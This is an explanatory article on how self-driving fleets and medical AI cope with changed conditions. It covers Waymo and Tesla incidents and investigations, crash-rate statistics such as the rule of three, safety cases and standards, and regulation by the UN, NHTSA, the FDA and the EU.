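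Waymo blames software that wrongly gave priority to avoiding other freeway hazards "and/or" failed to recognise the construction zone. These faults need different fixes. More examples of cones and signs may help a car that doesn't recognise the zone, but they alone won't help one that recognises it and swerves into it to avoid something else, because that car's priorities need to change. Waymo does say that the cars in Phoenix didn't recognise the closure signs. This is a clearer report of a recognition failure than anything in its school bus or flooding recall, but it doesn't show that such signs were rare in the training data.

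The remedy addressed both faults and added a fallback. The new software recognises construction zones better, gives them more weight and slows the car when it may be in one. Waymo also gave its remote staff more ways to help a car that has entered a zone. These changes should make the cars safer whichever fault was responsible, but if the incidents stop, it will be hard to tell which change stopped them.

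After the Phoenix events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had made changes, including better awareness of closures. The Bay Area events followed within a month. The fix for planned closures, which the company can look up in advance, evidently didn't cover cases where cars drove between cones on an open freeway.

### Tesla's cameras in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers and brakes but requires a human driver to watch the road and take over when necessary. In mid-2021, Tesla began replacing its combination of cameras and radar with cameras alone, and introduced software to detect when camera visibility is poor so that the car can warn the driver. In the terms used earlier, this software is meant to recognise a shift in the inputs and trigger deferral.

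NHTSA opened an investigation into Tesla's FSD system in October 2024 after four crashes in sun glare, fog or airborne dust, one of which killed a pedestrian. By March 2026 it had identified nine such crashes. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2026) reports that in the crashes the agency reviewed, the system failed to detect common conditions that impaired its view, or gave no warning until immediately before the crash. Tesla's records revealed further crashes of this kind, and in each one FSD had lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

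A warning that late is of little use because, at 60 mph, a driver who needs two seconds to look up and brake travels about 54 metres before the car begins to slow.

Of the three causes, a failed fallback has the strongest support. The human driver was the fallback, and NHTSA thinks the drivers may not have known that the system could no longer detect its surroundings properly. In 2024, Tesla also made its "FSD Degraded" alert less noticeable by changing its colour from red to yellow and removing the chime. NHTSA's *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026) asks what led to that decision and whether Tesla studied its effect on safety.

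The evidence on design is less complete. Radar can often detect a vehicle through fog that blinds a camera, so removing it is an obvious possible cause of the nine crashes. NHTSA has asked for everything connected with an internal Tesla document entitled "Radar Saves Us", which it considers relevant to the limits of a camera-only system. The title isn't evidence that radar would have prevented any of the crashes. The agency has also asked what Tesla changed to reduce needless braking in poor visibility, and whether those changes caused the system to miss more real hazards. Uber had tried to manage the same trade-off between false alarms and misses with its one-second delay.

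Tesla began work on an update to the detection software in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash to NHTSA. Tesla's own analysis found that the update might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it, though it would not necessarily have prevented them. In April 2025 the company said that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the problem of glare. Eleven months later, NHTSA still didn't know which cars used the new processing. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has written that "Tesla FSD can operate in all conditions", and the agency has asked Tesla whether that is accurate.

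Calculating a crash rate for fog or glare from the nine crashes would require the mileage driven in those conditions. NHTSA has asked for the monthly mileage driven with FSD, but not for that breakdown. It also believes that gaps in Tesla's data may have led to under-reporting. Crash reports omit the times when the cameras were impaired and no crash occurred, so they can't show how often the detector works.

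The investigation now covers about 3.2 million vehicles (NHTSA, 2026). It has reached the engineering analysis, the last investigative step according to Electrek's *NHTSA targets Tesla’s ‘Radar Saves Us’ document in FSD crash probe* (2026). In August, NHTSA gave Tesla until 23 September to answer eight of the agency's 24 questions (*Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01*, NHTSA, 2026).

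In a question that kept its original deadline of 12 August, NHTSA asked Tesla how many examples of fog, glare and airborne dust were in the data used to train, validate and test two versions of its detection software. It also asked for each version's decision threshold and its counts of correct detections, misses and false alarms. If the training data contained few such examples and the detector missed most of them in testing, a lack of data would be a plausible cause. If the data contained thousands and the detector caught most of them at a lower threshold, Tesla's choice of threshold would be the more likely cause.

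## Crash statistics from robotaxi fleets

Researchers calculate a robotaxi fleet's crash rate, which accident investigations can't show, by dividing its crashes by its miles. They then compare the result with the rate for human drivers. This comparison requires no access to the software, but serious crashes are so rare that it requires data from a great many miles.

### The rule of three

Suppose a fleet has driven n miles without a death and its true death rate is r per mile. The probability of such a clean record is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is very close to e^(−rn). The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this probability falls to 5%:

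e^(−rn) = 0.05, so r = ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

If a fleet drives n miles without a death, the 95% upper confidence limit on its death rate is about 3/n deaths per mile, which statisticians call the rule of three. After three million miles without a death, for example, the upper limit is about one death per million miles.

American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles in 2013. Kalra and Paddock (2016) estimated in *Driving to Safety* that a fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles (3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸)) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher. Driving that far would take 100 cars 12.5 years at 25 mph, day and night.

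Each death during the test raises the requirement.

| Deaths during the test | 95% upper limit on the expected number | Miles needed to show a rate below 1.09 per 100 million |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0 | 275 million |
| 1 | 4.7 | 435 million |
| 2 | 6.3 | 578 million |
| 5 | 10.5 | 964 million |

A fleet only slightly safer than human drivers needs far more miles to prove it than a much safer fleet does, because its death rate is close to theirs. Kalra and Paddock calculated that a fleet with a death rate 20% below the human one would need about 11 billion miles for an 80% chance of proving that it was safer. Estimating a rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles to within 20% would take 8.8 billion miles. A fleet with a fifth of the human death rate would have an 87% chance of proving that it was safer after 578 million miles.

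Injuries are about 70 times as common as deaths, so it takes fewer miles to show a reduction in them. Kalra and Paddock found by the same method that 161 million miles would be enough to show a 20% reduction in reported injuries.

### Waymo's record

Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, according to Waymo. The company estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas would have had 841 more injury crashes, which makes Waymo's rate 82% lower. These figures imply about 183 injury crashes for Waymo and 1,024 for human drivers. If the human figure is exact, the 95% confidence interval for the reduction is about 79% to 85%.

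Waymo vehicles were in three crashes that caused a serious injury or death, compared with an expected 58, a reduction of 95%. The interval is wider, at about 85% to 99%, because the count is so small. Waymo leaves a crash out of this category until it has obtained the police report, so the count may rise.

The reduction varies by type of crash.

| Type of injury crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
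|---|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at an intersection | 404 | 15 | 96% |
| Front of one vehicle into rear of another | 169 | 88 | 48% |
| Involving a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |
| Single vehicle | 72 | 2 | 97% |
| Involving a cyclist | 65 | 9 | 86% |
| Involving a motorcyclist | 43 | 8 | 82% |

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) is an earlier, peer-reviewed version of this comparison by Waymo's engineers, covering 56.7 million miles. It found the largest reduction at intersections. Front-to-rear collisions now make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes, and a car can do little to avoid being hit from behind.

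The best independent check comes from the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group funded by insurers. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, studied about 50 million driverless Waymo miles from 2021 to 2024. They read the description of every crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes. Its rate was 1.28 per million miles, 68% lower than the 4.06 for human drivers (95% confidence interval 60% to 75%). In two-vehicle collisions, Waymo cars rear-ended another vehicle twice and were rear-ended 13 times.

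Other robotaxi companies don't publish their mileage, so no comparable figures exist for them (IIHS, *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people*, 2026). *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) covers every company that reports crashes to the federal government, but without mileage data it can compare only the mix of crash types.

### Building a human benchmark

Waymo estimates the human crash rate from police-reported crashes and traffic counts in the counties where it operates, excluding freeways. It then makes two adjustments that raise the estimate.

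The first adjustment to the human benchmark is for location. Dense districts have more crashes per mile, and robotaxis drive there more than most cars do. Suppose human drivers have 2 injury crashes per million miles in a city's suburbs and 8 in its centre, and drive 20% of their miles in the centre, so their average is 3.2. If robotaxis drive 75% of their miles in the centre, the fair benchmark uses importance weighting to match the human rates to that mix, which gives 0.25 × 2 + 0.75 × 8 = 6.5 injury crashes per million miles.

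The second is for unreported crashes. The federal government estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police, so Waymo divides the police-reported rate by 0.68. Without this step, its overall reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. Waymo acknowledges that a single national percentage may be wrong for a particular city.

Comparisons also depend on whether crashes or crashed vehicles are counted. American police recorded 1.9 crashes per million miles in 2022 but 3.3 crashed vehicles, because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. A robotaxi company counts each of its own vehicles that crashes, so its rate should be compared with the 3.3 figure. Using 1.9 would make the fleet look almost twice as dangerous by comparison.

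Results by city show how much the benchmark can affect the conclusion.

| Area | Waymo miles to June 2026 | Waymo injury crashes per million miles | Waymo's human benchmark | Reduction, by Waymo's figures | Reduction in police-reportable crashes, Teoh and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% | 76% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% | 35% |
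| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% | 71% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% | None (3% higher) |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% | Not studied |

Austin's result in the IIHS study is weak evidence because it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles. San Francisco's result is harder to dismiss. Streetsblog USA's *report waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) suggests that inconsistent standards for which crashes are police-reportable may be responsible. That is probably part of the explanation, since Teoh and colleagues found a larger reduction, 76%, when they counted only injury crashes in San Francisco.

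The human benchmarks for San Francisco also differ greatly. Teoh and colleagues put the human rate of injury crashes in the area at 1.27 per million miles. Dividing by 0.68 to account for unreported crashes gives 1.87, still far below Waymo's 6.71. The same correction to their figures gives 1.96 for Phoenix and 2.54 for Los Angeles, almost exactly Waymo's benchmarks. The San Francisco difference probably reflects geography, because Teoh and colleagues averaged over the whole urban area, while Waymo gave most weight to the streets its cars use most. Waymo's approach seems fairer for San Francisco, but it makes the 90% reduction depend heavily on the location adjustment. With a benchmark of 1.87, the reduction would be 64%.

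### Criticisms and replies

The average human crash rate includes crashes by people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone. Teoh and colleagues argue that a crash rate below this average doesn't by itself make a fleet safe. Waymo replies that comparing its cars with the average shows their effect on today's roads, and that nobody knows how many miles sober, attentive people drive. It also cites a study with the insurer Swiss Re, in which its cars had 92% fewer injury claims than all human-driven vehicles and 90% fewer than recent models. The comparison with recent models addresses the objection that the benchmark includes old cars, but both groups still include drunk, tired and distracted drivers.

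Robotaxis often drive empty, so there are fewer people in them to injure. Teoh and colleagues found that 31 of Waymo's 64 crashes involved an empty car. Waymo points out that airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside, and that crashes with an airbag deployment also fell by 82%. This suggests that empty seats explain little of the reduction.

Waymo counts a crash only if something touched its car while the car was in traffic. Police data count human drivers' vehicles the same way, so the comparison is consistent. But if a robotaxi stops in a junction and two other drivers collide while avoiding it, Waymo's crash rate doesn't include that collision.

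It is still unclear whether the fleet reduces deaths. Waymo doesn't report fatal crashes separately and says it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result. Its most serious category contains three crashes, which include any it has confirmed as fatal. In the IIHS data, human drivers were involved in about 2.2 fatal crashes per 100 million miles on comparable roads, which would mean about six over Waymo's mileage. This rate is higher than 1.09 partly because it counts every vehicle involved. If Waymo has had at most one fatal crash, the reduction is statistically significant by this benchmark, but two or three could be due to chance. Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crash in the first 50 million miles, but a fleet as dangerous as human drivers would have had about a one-in-three chance of the same result.

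Waymo has also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation. Its software avoided all of them when it replaced the driver who started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. The results are useful evidence about familiar kinds of crash, but they depend on the simulator and come from a single suburb.

### What changes in a new city

A crash rate is an average over the conditions in which the fleet drove. About 89% of Waymo's reported miles come from Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles, and Waymo notes that none of its reported cities has appreciable snowfall. Suppose a fleet with the following crash rates expands to a city with busier streets and winter snow.

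| Condition | Injury crashes per million miles | Share of miles in current cities | Share of miles in new city |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet streets | 0.40 | 80% | 40% |
| Busy streets | 1.75 | 20% | 50% |
| Snow | Unknown | 0% | 10% |

The fleet's current average is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.67, the same as Waymo's. In the new city, quiet and busy streets alone contribute 0.4 × 0.40 + 0.5 × 1.75, or about 1.04. The total is therefore at least 54% higher, although the cars drive as well as before on both kinds of street. The new average is 1.24 if the rate in snow is 2, and 3.04 if it is 20. The human rate will also differ in the new city, so the company needs a new benchmark.

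It takes many local miles to estimate a fleet's local crash rate precisely. If the fleet has one injury crash in its first million miles, the 95% confidence interval for its local rate is 0.03 to 5.6 crashes per million miles. That range includes rates far below the fleet's old average and rates above Waymo's overall human benchmark of 3.77. After ten million miles and 12 crashes, the interval is 0.6 to 2.1.

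Estimating the injury crash rate in snow takes even longer, because only 100,000 of the first million miles are in snow. If none of those miles ends in an injury crash, the rule of three gives an upper limit of 30 per million miles. Bringing the limit below 3.77 would take about 800,000 miles in snow without an injury crash, which means driving about eight million miles in the city in all weather. For comparison, Waymo had driven 8.6 million miles in Atlanta by June 2026.

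Waymo's early figures for Atlanta are strong evidence of a reduction in injury crashes, but only weak evidence of a reduction in serious ones. Waymo first published crash rates for the area with data to March 2026, by which time it reported having driven 5.4 million miles there. By June its cars had been in about seven injury crashes, compared with 56 expected for human drivers. Waymo also reports a 100% reduction in serious crashes there, but only about two were expected for human drivers, and a fleet no safer than them would have had a 15% chance of recording none.

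A company-wide average would barely show a problem in one new area. If Atlanta's injury rate had been five times as high, Waymo's overall reduction would have fallen only from 82% to 79%.

### Predicting the next city's rate

An insurer has to price a fleet's liability coverage before the fleet has driven any local miles. Jang (2026), in *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift*, tested whether crash rates in three of Waymo's cities could predict the rate in a fourth, using 648 crashes of all severities from June 2025 to April 2026. A single average for all cities predicted the fourth city's rate badly. Models that allowed rates to vary by city did much better, but adding a measure of how similar the cities are did not clearly improve predictions. Jang estimates that reliably detecting such an improvement would take data from about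 twelve cities.

The differences between cities are probably smaller than Jang's figures suggest. Jang had no mileage by city for that period, so the paper divided the total according to each city's share of all miles up to December 2025. This undercounts recent driving where the fleet was growing fastest. Waymo's mileage reports imply that Austin had about 11% of the miles in the first three months of 2026, compared with the 6% Jang assumed, and that Phoenix had 27% instead of 40%. The last column shows the rates recalculated with the shares from those three months.

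| City | Crashes | Crashes per million miles, Jang | Recalculated |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco | 254 | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Los Angeles | 186 | 7.2 | 5.1 |
| Austin | 74 | 10.2 | 5.6 |
| Phoenix | 134 | 2.9 | 4.3 |

The recalculation reduces the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest from 3.5 to 1.7. It is rough, but it better fits Waymo's injury data, in which Austin has the lowest rate of the five areas.

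Jang's predictions are very uncertain for a city with no local miles. The 95% interval for Miami runs from 0.05 to 11.3 crashes per million miles. The central estimate of 0.68 is suspiciously low, because no city in the data had a rate below 2.9. The cross-city experiments described earlier could narrow such a range only if someone had shown that simulator performance predicts crashes on the road.

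### Freeways and software versions

Neither Waymo nor IIHS gives a crash rate for freeways. Waymo says it has driven too few freeway miles for a comparison, and it has since stopped driving on freeways. Freeways and interstates accounted for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes in the IIHS data, so the published reductions leave out a substantial part of ordinary driving.

The evidence on expansion within city streets is better. Waymo reported an 80% reduction in injury crashes at 7.1 million miles and 82% at 271.3 million, so there is no sign that growth has made the fleet less safe overall. In the IIHS study, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes fell from 1.75 per million miles in 2023 to 1.18 in 2024, but there were only 16 crashes in 2023, so the drop could be chance.

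These totals combine many software releases. Waymo argues that splitting them would leave too few miles for each release, and that recent driving dominates the total because the fleet has grown so fast. Both points are correct, but a new release can introduce a fault that none of its predecessors had. In spring 2026 the fleet drove about 51 million miles in three months, so a release used for two months at that pace would cover about 34 million miles. Even if no one died, the upper limit on its death rate under the rule of three would be 8.9 per 100 million miles, eight times the national rate. Waymo says it uses a separate assessment to decide beforehand whether a release is safe enough, and uses the crash data to check that process afterwards.

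### Safe on average, unsafe in one situation

A fleet can have a very low crash rate and still fail repeatedly in one rare situation. Suppose a certain hazard occurs once per million miles. Human drivers have an injury crash in one of every 1,000 encounters with it, and the fleet has one in every 20. The fleet is 50 times as likely as human drivers to have an injury crash in that situation, but this adds only 0.05 injury crashes per million miles. If its rate elsewhere is 0.67, its total is 0.72, still 81% below the human benchmark of 3.77.

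The school bus incidents are even harder to see in crash data, because a car that illegally passes a stopped bus without hitting anyone doesn't add to the crash rate.

A test for such a failure has to count encounters instead of miles. By the rule of three, showing that cars fail in fewer than one in 1,000 encounters takes about 3,000 encounters without a failure. Waymo's cars meet thousands of school buses a week, so the company could collect that evidence quickly if it checked every encounter. If a hazard occurs once per million miles, cars would have to drive about three billion miles to meet it 3,000 times, so the developer would have to stage most of the encounters on a test track or in a simulator.

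## Safety cases and regulations: what developers must show

A company may have crash rates from five cities, results from a few thousand staged encounters and a simulation study, but it still has to explain why this evidence justifies driving in a sixth city. A safety case sets out that explanation in a form that others can check. The UN's new rules for automated vehicles require a safety case, and a bill in the US Congress would too.

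### Claims, arguments and evidence

In a safety case, the developer breaks one broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough to test. The evidence for a claim might be a test result, a calculation or an inspection record, and the argument explains why that evidence supports the claim. Distribution shift usually undermines the argument rather than the evidence. If a fleet has stopped correctly for 3,000 school buses in Phoenix, that count is still accurate when the company expands to Pittsburgh, but the company needs a reason to expect the same behaviour there.

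Suppose a company wants to show that, provided its cars never drive in snow, they will have fewer injury crashes per mile than human drivers in a city with snowy winters. Its case might rest on four narrower claims.

| Claim | Evidence | Possible weakness |
|---|---|---|
| The cars drive as well on each type of street as they do elsewhere | Crash rates by street type, reweighted to the local mix | Local driving customs may make the same type of street more dangerous |
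| They handle local hazards, such as trams | Staged encounters and drives with a safety driver | The list of hazards may be incomplete |
| They recognise snow before it affects their driving | Recordings from winter test drives | The test drives may not include every kind of snowfall |
| A car that can't continue stops somewhere safe | Staged stops and records from other cities | Narrower streets may have no safe place to stop |

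In the previous section's example, the new city's crash rate was uncertain because nobody knew the rate in snow. If the cars don't drive in snow, they drive four miles on quiet streets for every five on busy ones, and the expected rate is (4 × 0.40 + 5 × 1.75)/9, or about 1.15 injury crashes per million miles. This calculation avoids the unknown rate, but the result now depends on the cars recognising snow in time.

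The broad claim holds only if all four narrower claims are true. If the company is 95% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 20%.

### Operating limits and the fallback

The operational design domain lists the streets, speeds, hours and weather in which a vehicle may drive itself. In the definition published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database, an automated driving system can manage every situation reasonably expected in its domain without further input from the driver. A company that includes a residential district on weekday mornings in the domain is therefore claiming that its cars can handle the school buses there.

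A car can leave its domain by crossing a boundary on the map, which is easy to prevent, or because conditions change around it, as when rain turns to snow. The second kind of exit is easier to detect if the company defines the car's limits by things the car can measure, such as visibility, instead of terms that are hard to check, such as "light rain". At 40 mph, a car that takes one second to respond and then brakes at 5 metres per second squared needs about 50 metres to stop. If it can see less than 50 metres ahead, it has to slow down or stop driving.

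A car that can't continue should reach a *minimal risk condition*, a stable stop in which a crash is as unlikely as the circumstances allow. Some systems first prompt a person in the car to take over. In an empty robotaxi, only a remote worker might be available to do so. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle regulations, a mandatory Chinese standard will apply to new models from July 2027 and require the car to carry out the stopping manoeuvre itself if the person in the car doesn't respond.

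Both detection and fallback have to work. If a car detects 95% of its exits from the domain and stops safely after 98% of those, it mishandles about 69 of every 1,000 exits.

A stop can also create a new danger. During San Francisco's power cut, for example, Waymo cars blocked junctions. According to the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), the engineering society SAE International commented in April 2026 that the draft UN regulation would require companies to report a car's failure to reach its fallback condition, but not a stop in an unsafe place or a conflict with other traffic on the way there. Under such a rule, a company could truthfully report no failures even if its stopped cars had blocked a fire engine.

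### Standards for hazards without a fault

Traditional car safety engineering deals mainly with broken parts and software faults. ISO 21448, an international standard from 2022, covers hazards that arise when everything works as designed but the design isn't good enough for the situation. It divides driving scenarios into four groups.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | Following another car in clear weather | A flooded fast road, after the first incident |
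| Unknown | An odd load on a roof rack, which nobody tested but the car handles well | A hazard that nobody has thought of and the car mishandles |

For known unsafe scenarios, developers change the design or exclude the scenario from the operating domain, then test again. They look for unknown ones by driving, randomly varying conditions in simulation and studying incidents. They can't show that none remain, so they aim to make the remaining risk acceptably small. A safe scenario can also become unsafe again, as happened with stopped school buses after Waymo's August 2025 software release.

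Good and Turing devised a way to estimate the probability that the next event will be of a kind not seen before. The estimate is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the total number of events. If a fleet has logged 10,000 unusual events and 40 kinds occurred only once, the chance that the next unusual event will be of a new kind is about 40/10,000, or 0.4%. ISO 21448 does not depend on this formula, but the formula illustrates how hard it is to assess the risk from unseen kinds of event. It assumes that the next event comes from the same distribution as the earlier ones, so the 0.4% doesn't apply in a new city. It also doesn't estimate how dangerous the new kinds of event will be.

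UL 4600, an American standard first published in 2020, lists the topics that a safety case has to cover and mistakes to avoid, but sets no pass mark for driving. Koopman, the engineer who criticised Waymo's handling of school buses, led the drafting. For machine learning, the developer has to argue that the labels are accurate, that no test data leaked into training, and that the training and test data cover the operational design domain, including rare but dangerous cases. The developer must also choose measurements that would reveal a false claim once the cars are in use. For the claim about snow in the earlier example, one measurement would be the number of times a car was still driving five minutes after snow began.

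ISO/PAS 8800, published in December 2024, covers data in more detail. Developers derive dataset requirements from the car's safety requirements, check the dataset against them and update it as conditions change. If the car must detect pedestrians on wet roads at night, for example, the developer has to specify what examples of such scenes the dataset needs and verify that it contains them. A company that had done this for its camera-visibility software could quickly answer NHTSA's question to Tesla about how many examples of fog, glare and dust its data contained.

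None of the three standards sets a number of examples that is enough in every case, and the theory described earlier suggests that no such number exists. The standards are also voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires them.

### The UN regulation

On 24 June 2026 a UN forum adopted the first global rules for fully automated driving, as two legal texts under separate international agreements. UN Regulation No. 185 suits countries such as Japan and EU members, where an authority approves each type of vehicle before sale. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 covers countries including the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

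The new rules for driverless vehicles require manufacturers to have an audited system for managing safety over the whole life of the product, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). Manufacturers must show that their test methods, including simulations, are credible and that the vehicle poses no unreasonable risk. After release, they must record safety data, monitor performance and report on it. According to GlobalAutoRegs, a co-chair of the drafting group said the texts rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests.

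The rules require automated driving to be at least as good as a competent human driver's. The crash comparisons use the average driver, which is a lower standard, so they can't show that a fleet meets this requirement.

An earlier UN regulation, No. 157 on automated lane keeping, shows how to make such a benchmark measurable. Its guidance models a careful driver who takes 0.4 seconds to perceive a risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking, then brakes at up to 0.774 times the acceleration of gravity. At 60 km/h, this driver needs roughly 40 metres to stop, so an automated car should also avoid a stationary obstacle that appears 50 metres ahead. Hitting one that appears 20 metres ahead isn't evidence that the car is worse than the model driver. The method works for braking and sudden lane changes, but nobody has an equivalent formula for deciding whether a police officer is signalling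 a car to go.

Reports differ on when the rules take effect. UN News expected them to take effect about a month after adoption, while The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) gives January 2027. The later date fits Regulation No. 185, because such regulations normally take effect at least six months after the UN notifies governments.

The global technical regulation does not bind any company until a country adopts it. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each country is expected to start incorporating all or part of the regulation into national law or explain in writing why it can't. The EU has had its own approval rules for fully automated vehicles since 2022, under the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022). The UN drafting group expects at least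 two rounds of amendments to its texts.

### US federal rules

The United States voted for the UN rules but has no federal standard for how well an automated vehicle must drive. According to the Congressional Research Service (2026), regulators wrote the existing standards mainly for vehicles with human drivers, and states have taken different approaches.

NHTSA therefore acts mostly after something has gone wrong. Companies must report certain crashes, and NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) counts 517 reported crashes involving automated driving systems from June to December 2025. The agency's follow-up with companies, which also covers driver-assistance systems, had contributed to seven investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026.

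In March 2026 NHTSA began work on a performance standard for automated vehicles. By law, such a standard must be objective and practicable. The agency's head, Jonathan Morrison, wants to define what these vehicles must be able to do and write tests for those abilities, so that manufacturers can know "with certainty" whether their vehicles comply. He aims to finish before President Trump's term ends in January 2029 (Claims Journal, *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push*, 2026). NHTSA also plans guidance on safety cases (Venable, *The On-Ramp*, 2026). But in June 2026 it withdrew a proposed voluntary national programme for evaluating automated vehicles (Crowell & Moring, *NHTSA Proposes Updates to Federal Brake Standards for Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026).

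Most of the agency's concrete proposals so far concern equipment. It would let vehicles without manual controls omit things that only a human driver needs, such as windscreen wipers and a brake pedal.

One existing procedure deals with distribution shift. A company needs an exemption to sell or operate vehicles that don't meet the equipment standards. Since June 2025 NHTSA has reviewed applications under a new approach, in which an exemption would come with an operating permission that fits what the system can do now. The company could start with slow driving in one district and later ask for more, and NHTSA could change the conditions if a safety problem appeared. However, a robotaxi based on an ordinary car with a steering wheel usually needs no exemption because it already meets the standards, so NHTSA can't use this procedure to limit where it drives.

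A bill before Congress, the SELF DRIVE Act, would require a safety case for each version of an automated driving system. A House panel advanced it by 12 votes to 11 in February 2026, according to *Congress moves to set national rules for self-driving cars, overriding states* (Briceno, 2026). Under the January draft, as the law firm Sidley describes it in *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles*, a manufacturer would have to explain how the vehicle recognises the edge of its operational design domain, reaches a minimal risk condition and responds to school buses and emergency vehicles. The manufacturer would not need approval before selling the vehicle and would have to show the government the safety case only on request. The draft would also stop states from banning the sale of a system whose manufacturer has developed a safety case. The bill will lapse if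 it doesn't pass before the new Congress meets in January 2027.

### Changing a medical model after approval

A medical model that is never updated becomes outdated as scanners, patients and treatments change. Retraining it on recent data may restore its accuracy, but the regulator has not reviewed the new version. Makers would rarely update their models if every update needed a full review, but if updates never needed one, the reviewed version would soon be out of use.

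The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) addresses this with the *predetermined change control plan*, which Congress authorised in December 2022. The maker submits a plan for future changes with the device, and the FDA reviews both together. The agency published final guidance for AI devices in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025. For a program that detects pneumonia on chest X-rays, the plan might contain the following:

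1. *Planned changes.* The maker lists specific changes, such as retraining the model to work with one more make of scanner. They must keep the device within its approved use, so the maker couldn't use the plan to add cancer detection.
2. *Modification protocol.* The maker describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it, and sets the pass mark in advance. Here the test might use 300 pneumonia cases from hospitals that supplied no training data, with a lower 95% confidence limit for sensitivity of at least 85%.
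3. *Impact assessment.* The maker compares the device with each change to the device without any, weighs the benefits and risks, and considers how the changes could affect one another.

If the retrained model finds 270 of the 300 cases, its sensitivity is 90% and the lower limit is about 86.6%, so the maker can release it without a new application. If it found 90 of 100 cases, the lower limit would be about 84% and the model would fail. A change outside the plan generally needs a new application if it could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

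The details of the protocol matter because a maker can test more than one version. A version with a true sensitivity of only 85% has about a 2.5% chance of passing by luck. If the maker tests 20 such versions, each on new cases, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Reusing the same 300 cases saves money but gradually tunes the model to them. Sensitivity could also fall by ten points over five updates if each version only has to come within two points of the last one. The impact assessment guards against this by comparing the updated device with the unchanged one.

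The plan covers only changes to the device that its maker foresaw. The breast-screening program's recall rate tripled after an update to another company's X-ray machines, while the program itself stayed the same. A maker could include new thresholds for such updates in its plan, but it would still depend on the clinic to report the updates.

The FDA's position on how devices perform in use is less settled. In draft guidance from January 2025, the agency encourages makers to describe how they will monitor a device after release. On 30 September 2025 it asked the public how to measure the performance of AI devices in practice, with comments due by 1 December. It asked which measures and data sources work, what should trigger a response and how clinicians' behaviour affects the results. The request for information created no new duty for makers or hospitals.

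Hospitals use some medical models that the FDA has not reviewed. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's original sepsis model without FDA authorisation, so neither a change plan nor an FDA monitoring condition applied to it.

### The EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act sets broader duties for "high-risk" systems, which include AI in many medical devices. Training, validation and test data must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also take account of the place and setting where the system will be used. A maker that trained on scans from one university clinic would therefore have to explain why those scans represent the district hospitals that will buy the product.

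The system must also be appropriately accurate and robust throughout its life, and the maker must state its accuracy in the instructions for use. If the system keeps learning after release, the maker must reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into its later training. This can happen with medical records when treatment based on the system's outputs changes the data it later learns from. Hospitals that control the input data must make sure that the data suit the system's purpose.

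The Act deals with updates much as the FDA does. A change to a continuously learning system doesn't require a new assessment if the maker described the change in the original one. The Act gives no figure for "appropriate" accuracy or "sufficiently" representative data. Technical standards are supposed to supply the detail, and slow progress on them was a main reason for postponing the duties.

An amendment in force since July 2026 delayed the EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems (*EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, National Law Review, 2026). They now apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as triage of emergency patients, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. Meanwhile, medical devices still need approval under separate EU law.

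The EU AI Act's requirements largely do not apply to cars, which EU vehicle-approval law covers instead. Legislators must take the Act's requirements into account when they write new rules under that law. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed treating medical devices the same way.

### What authorised devices disclose

Public records suggest that makers often obtained authorisation without publishing much evidence about how their devices perform at new hospitals. In *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA authorised between 2015 and 2020. The summaries for 93 devices (72%) did not report testing at more than one site. Eight reported testing at two sites, and 29 (22%) at three or more. For 126 devices, the studies used only past data.

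A maker may have given the FDA more evidence than the summary shows, so these figures measure disclosure rather than testing. Even if the FDA has seen more evidence, a hospital can't use it to judge whether a program will work on its own scanners.

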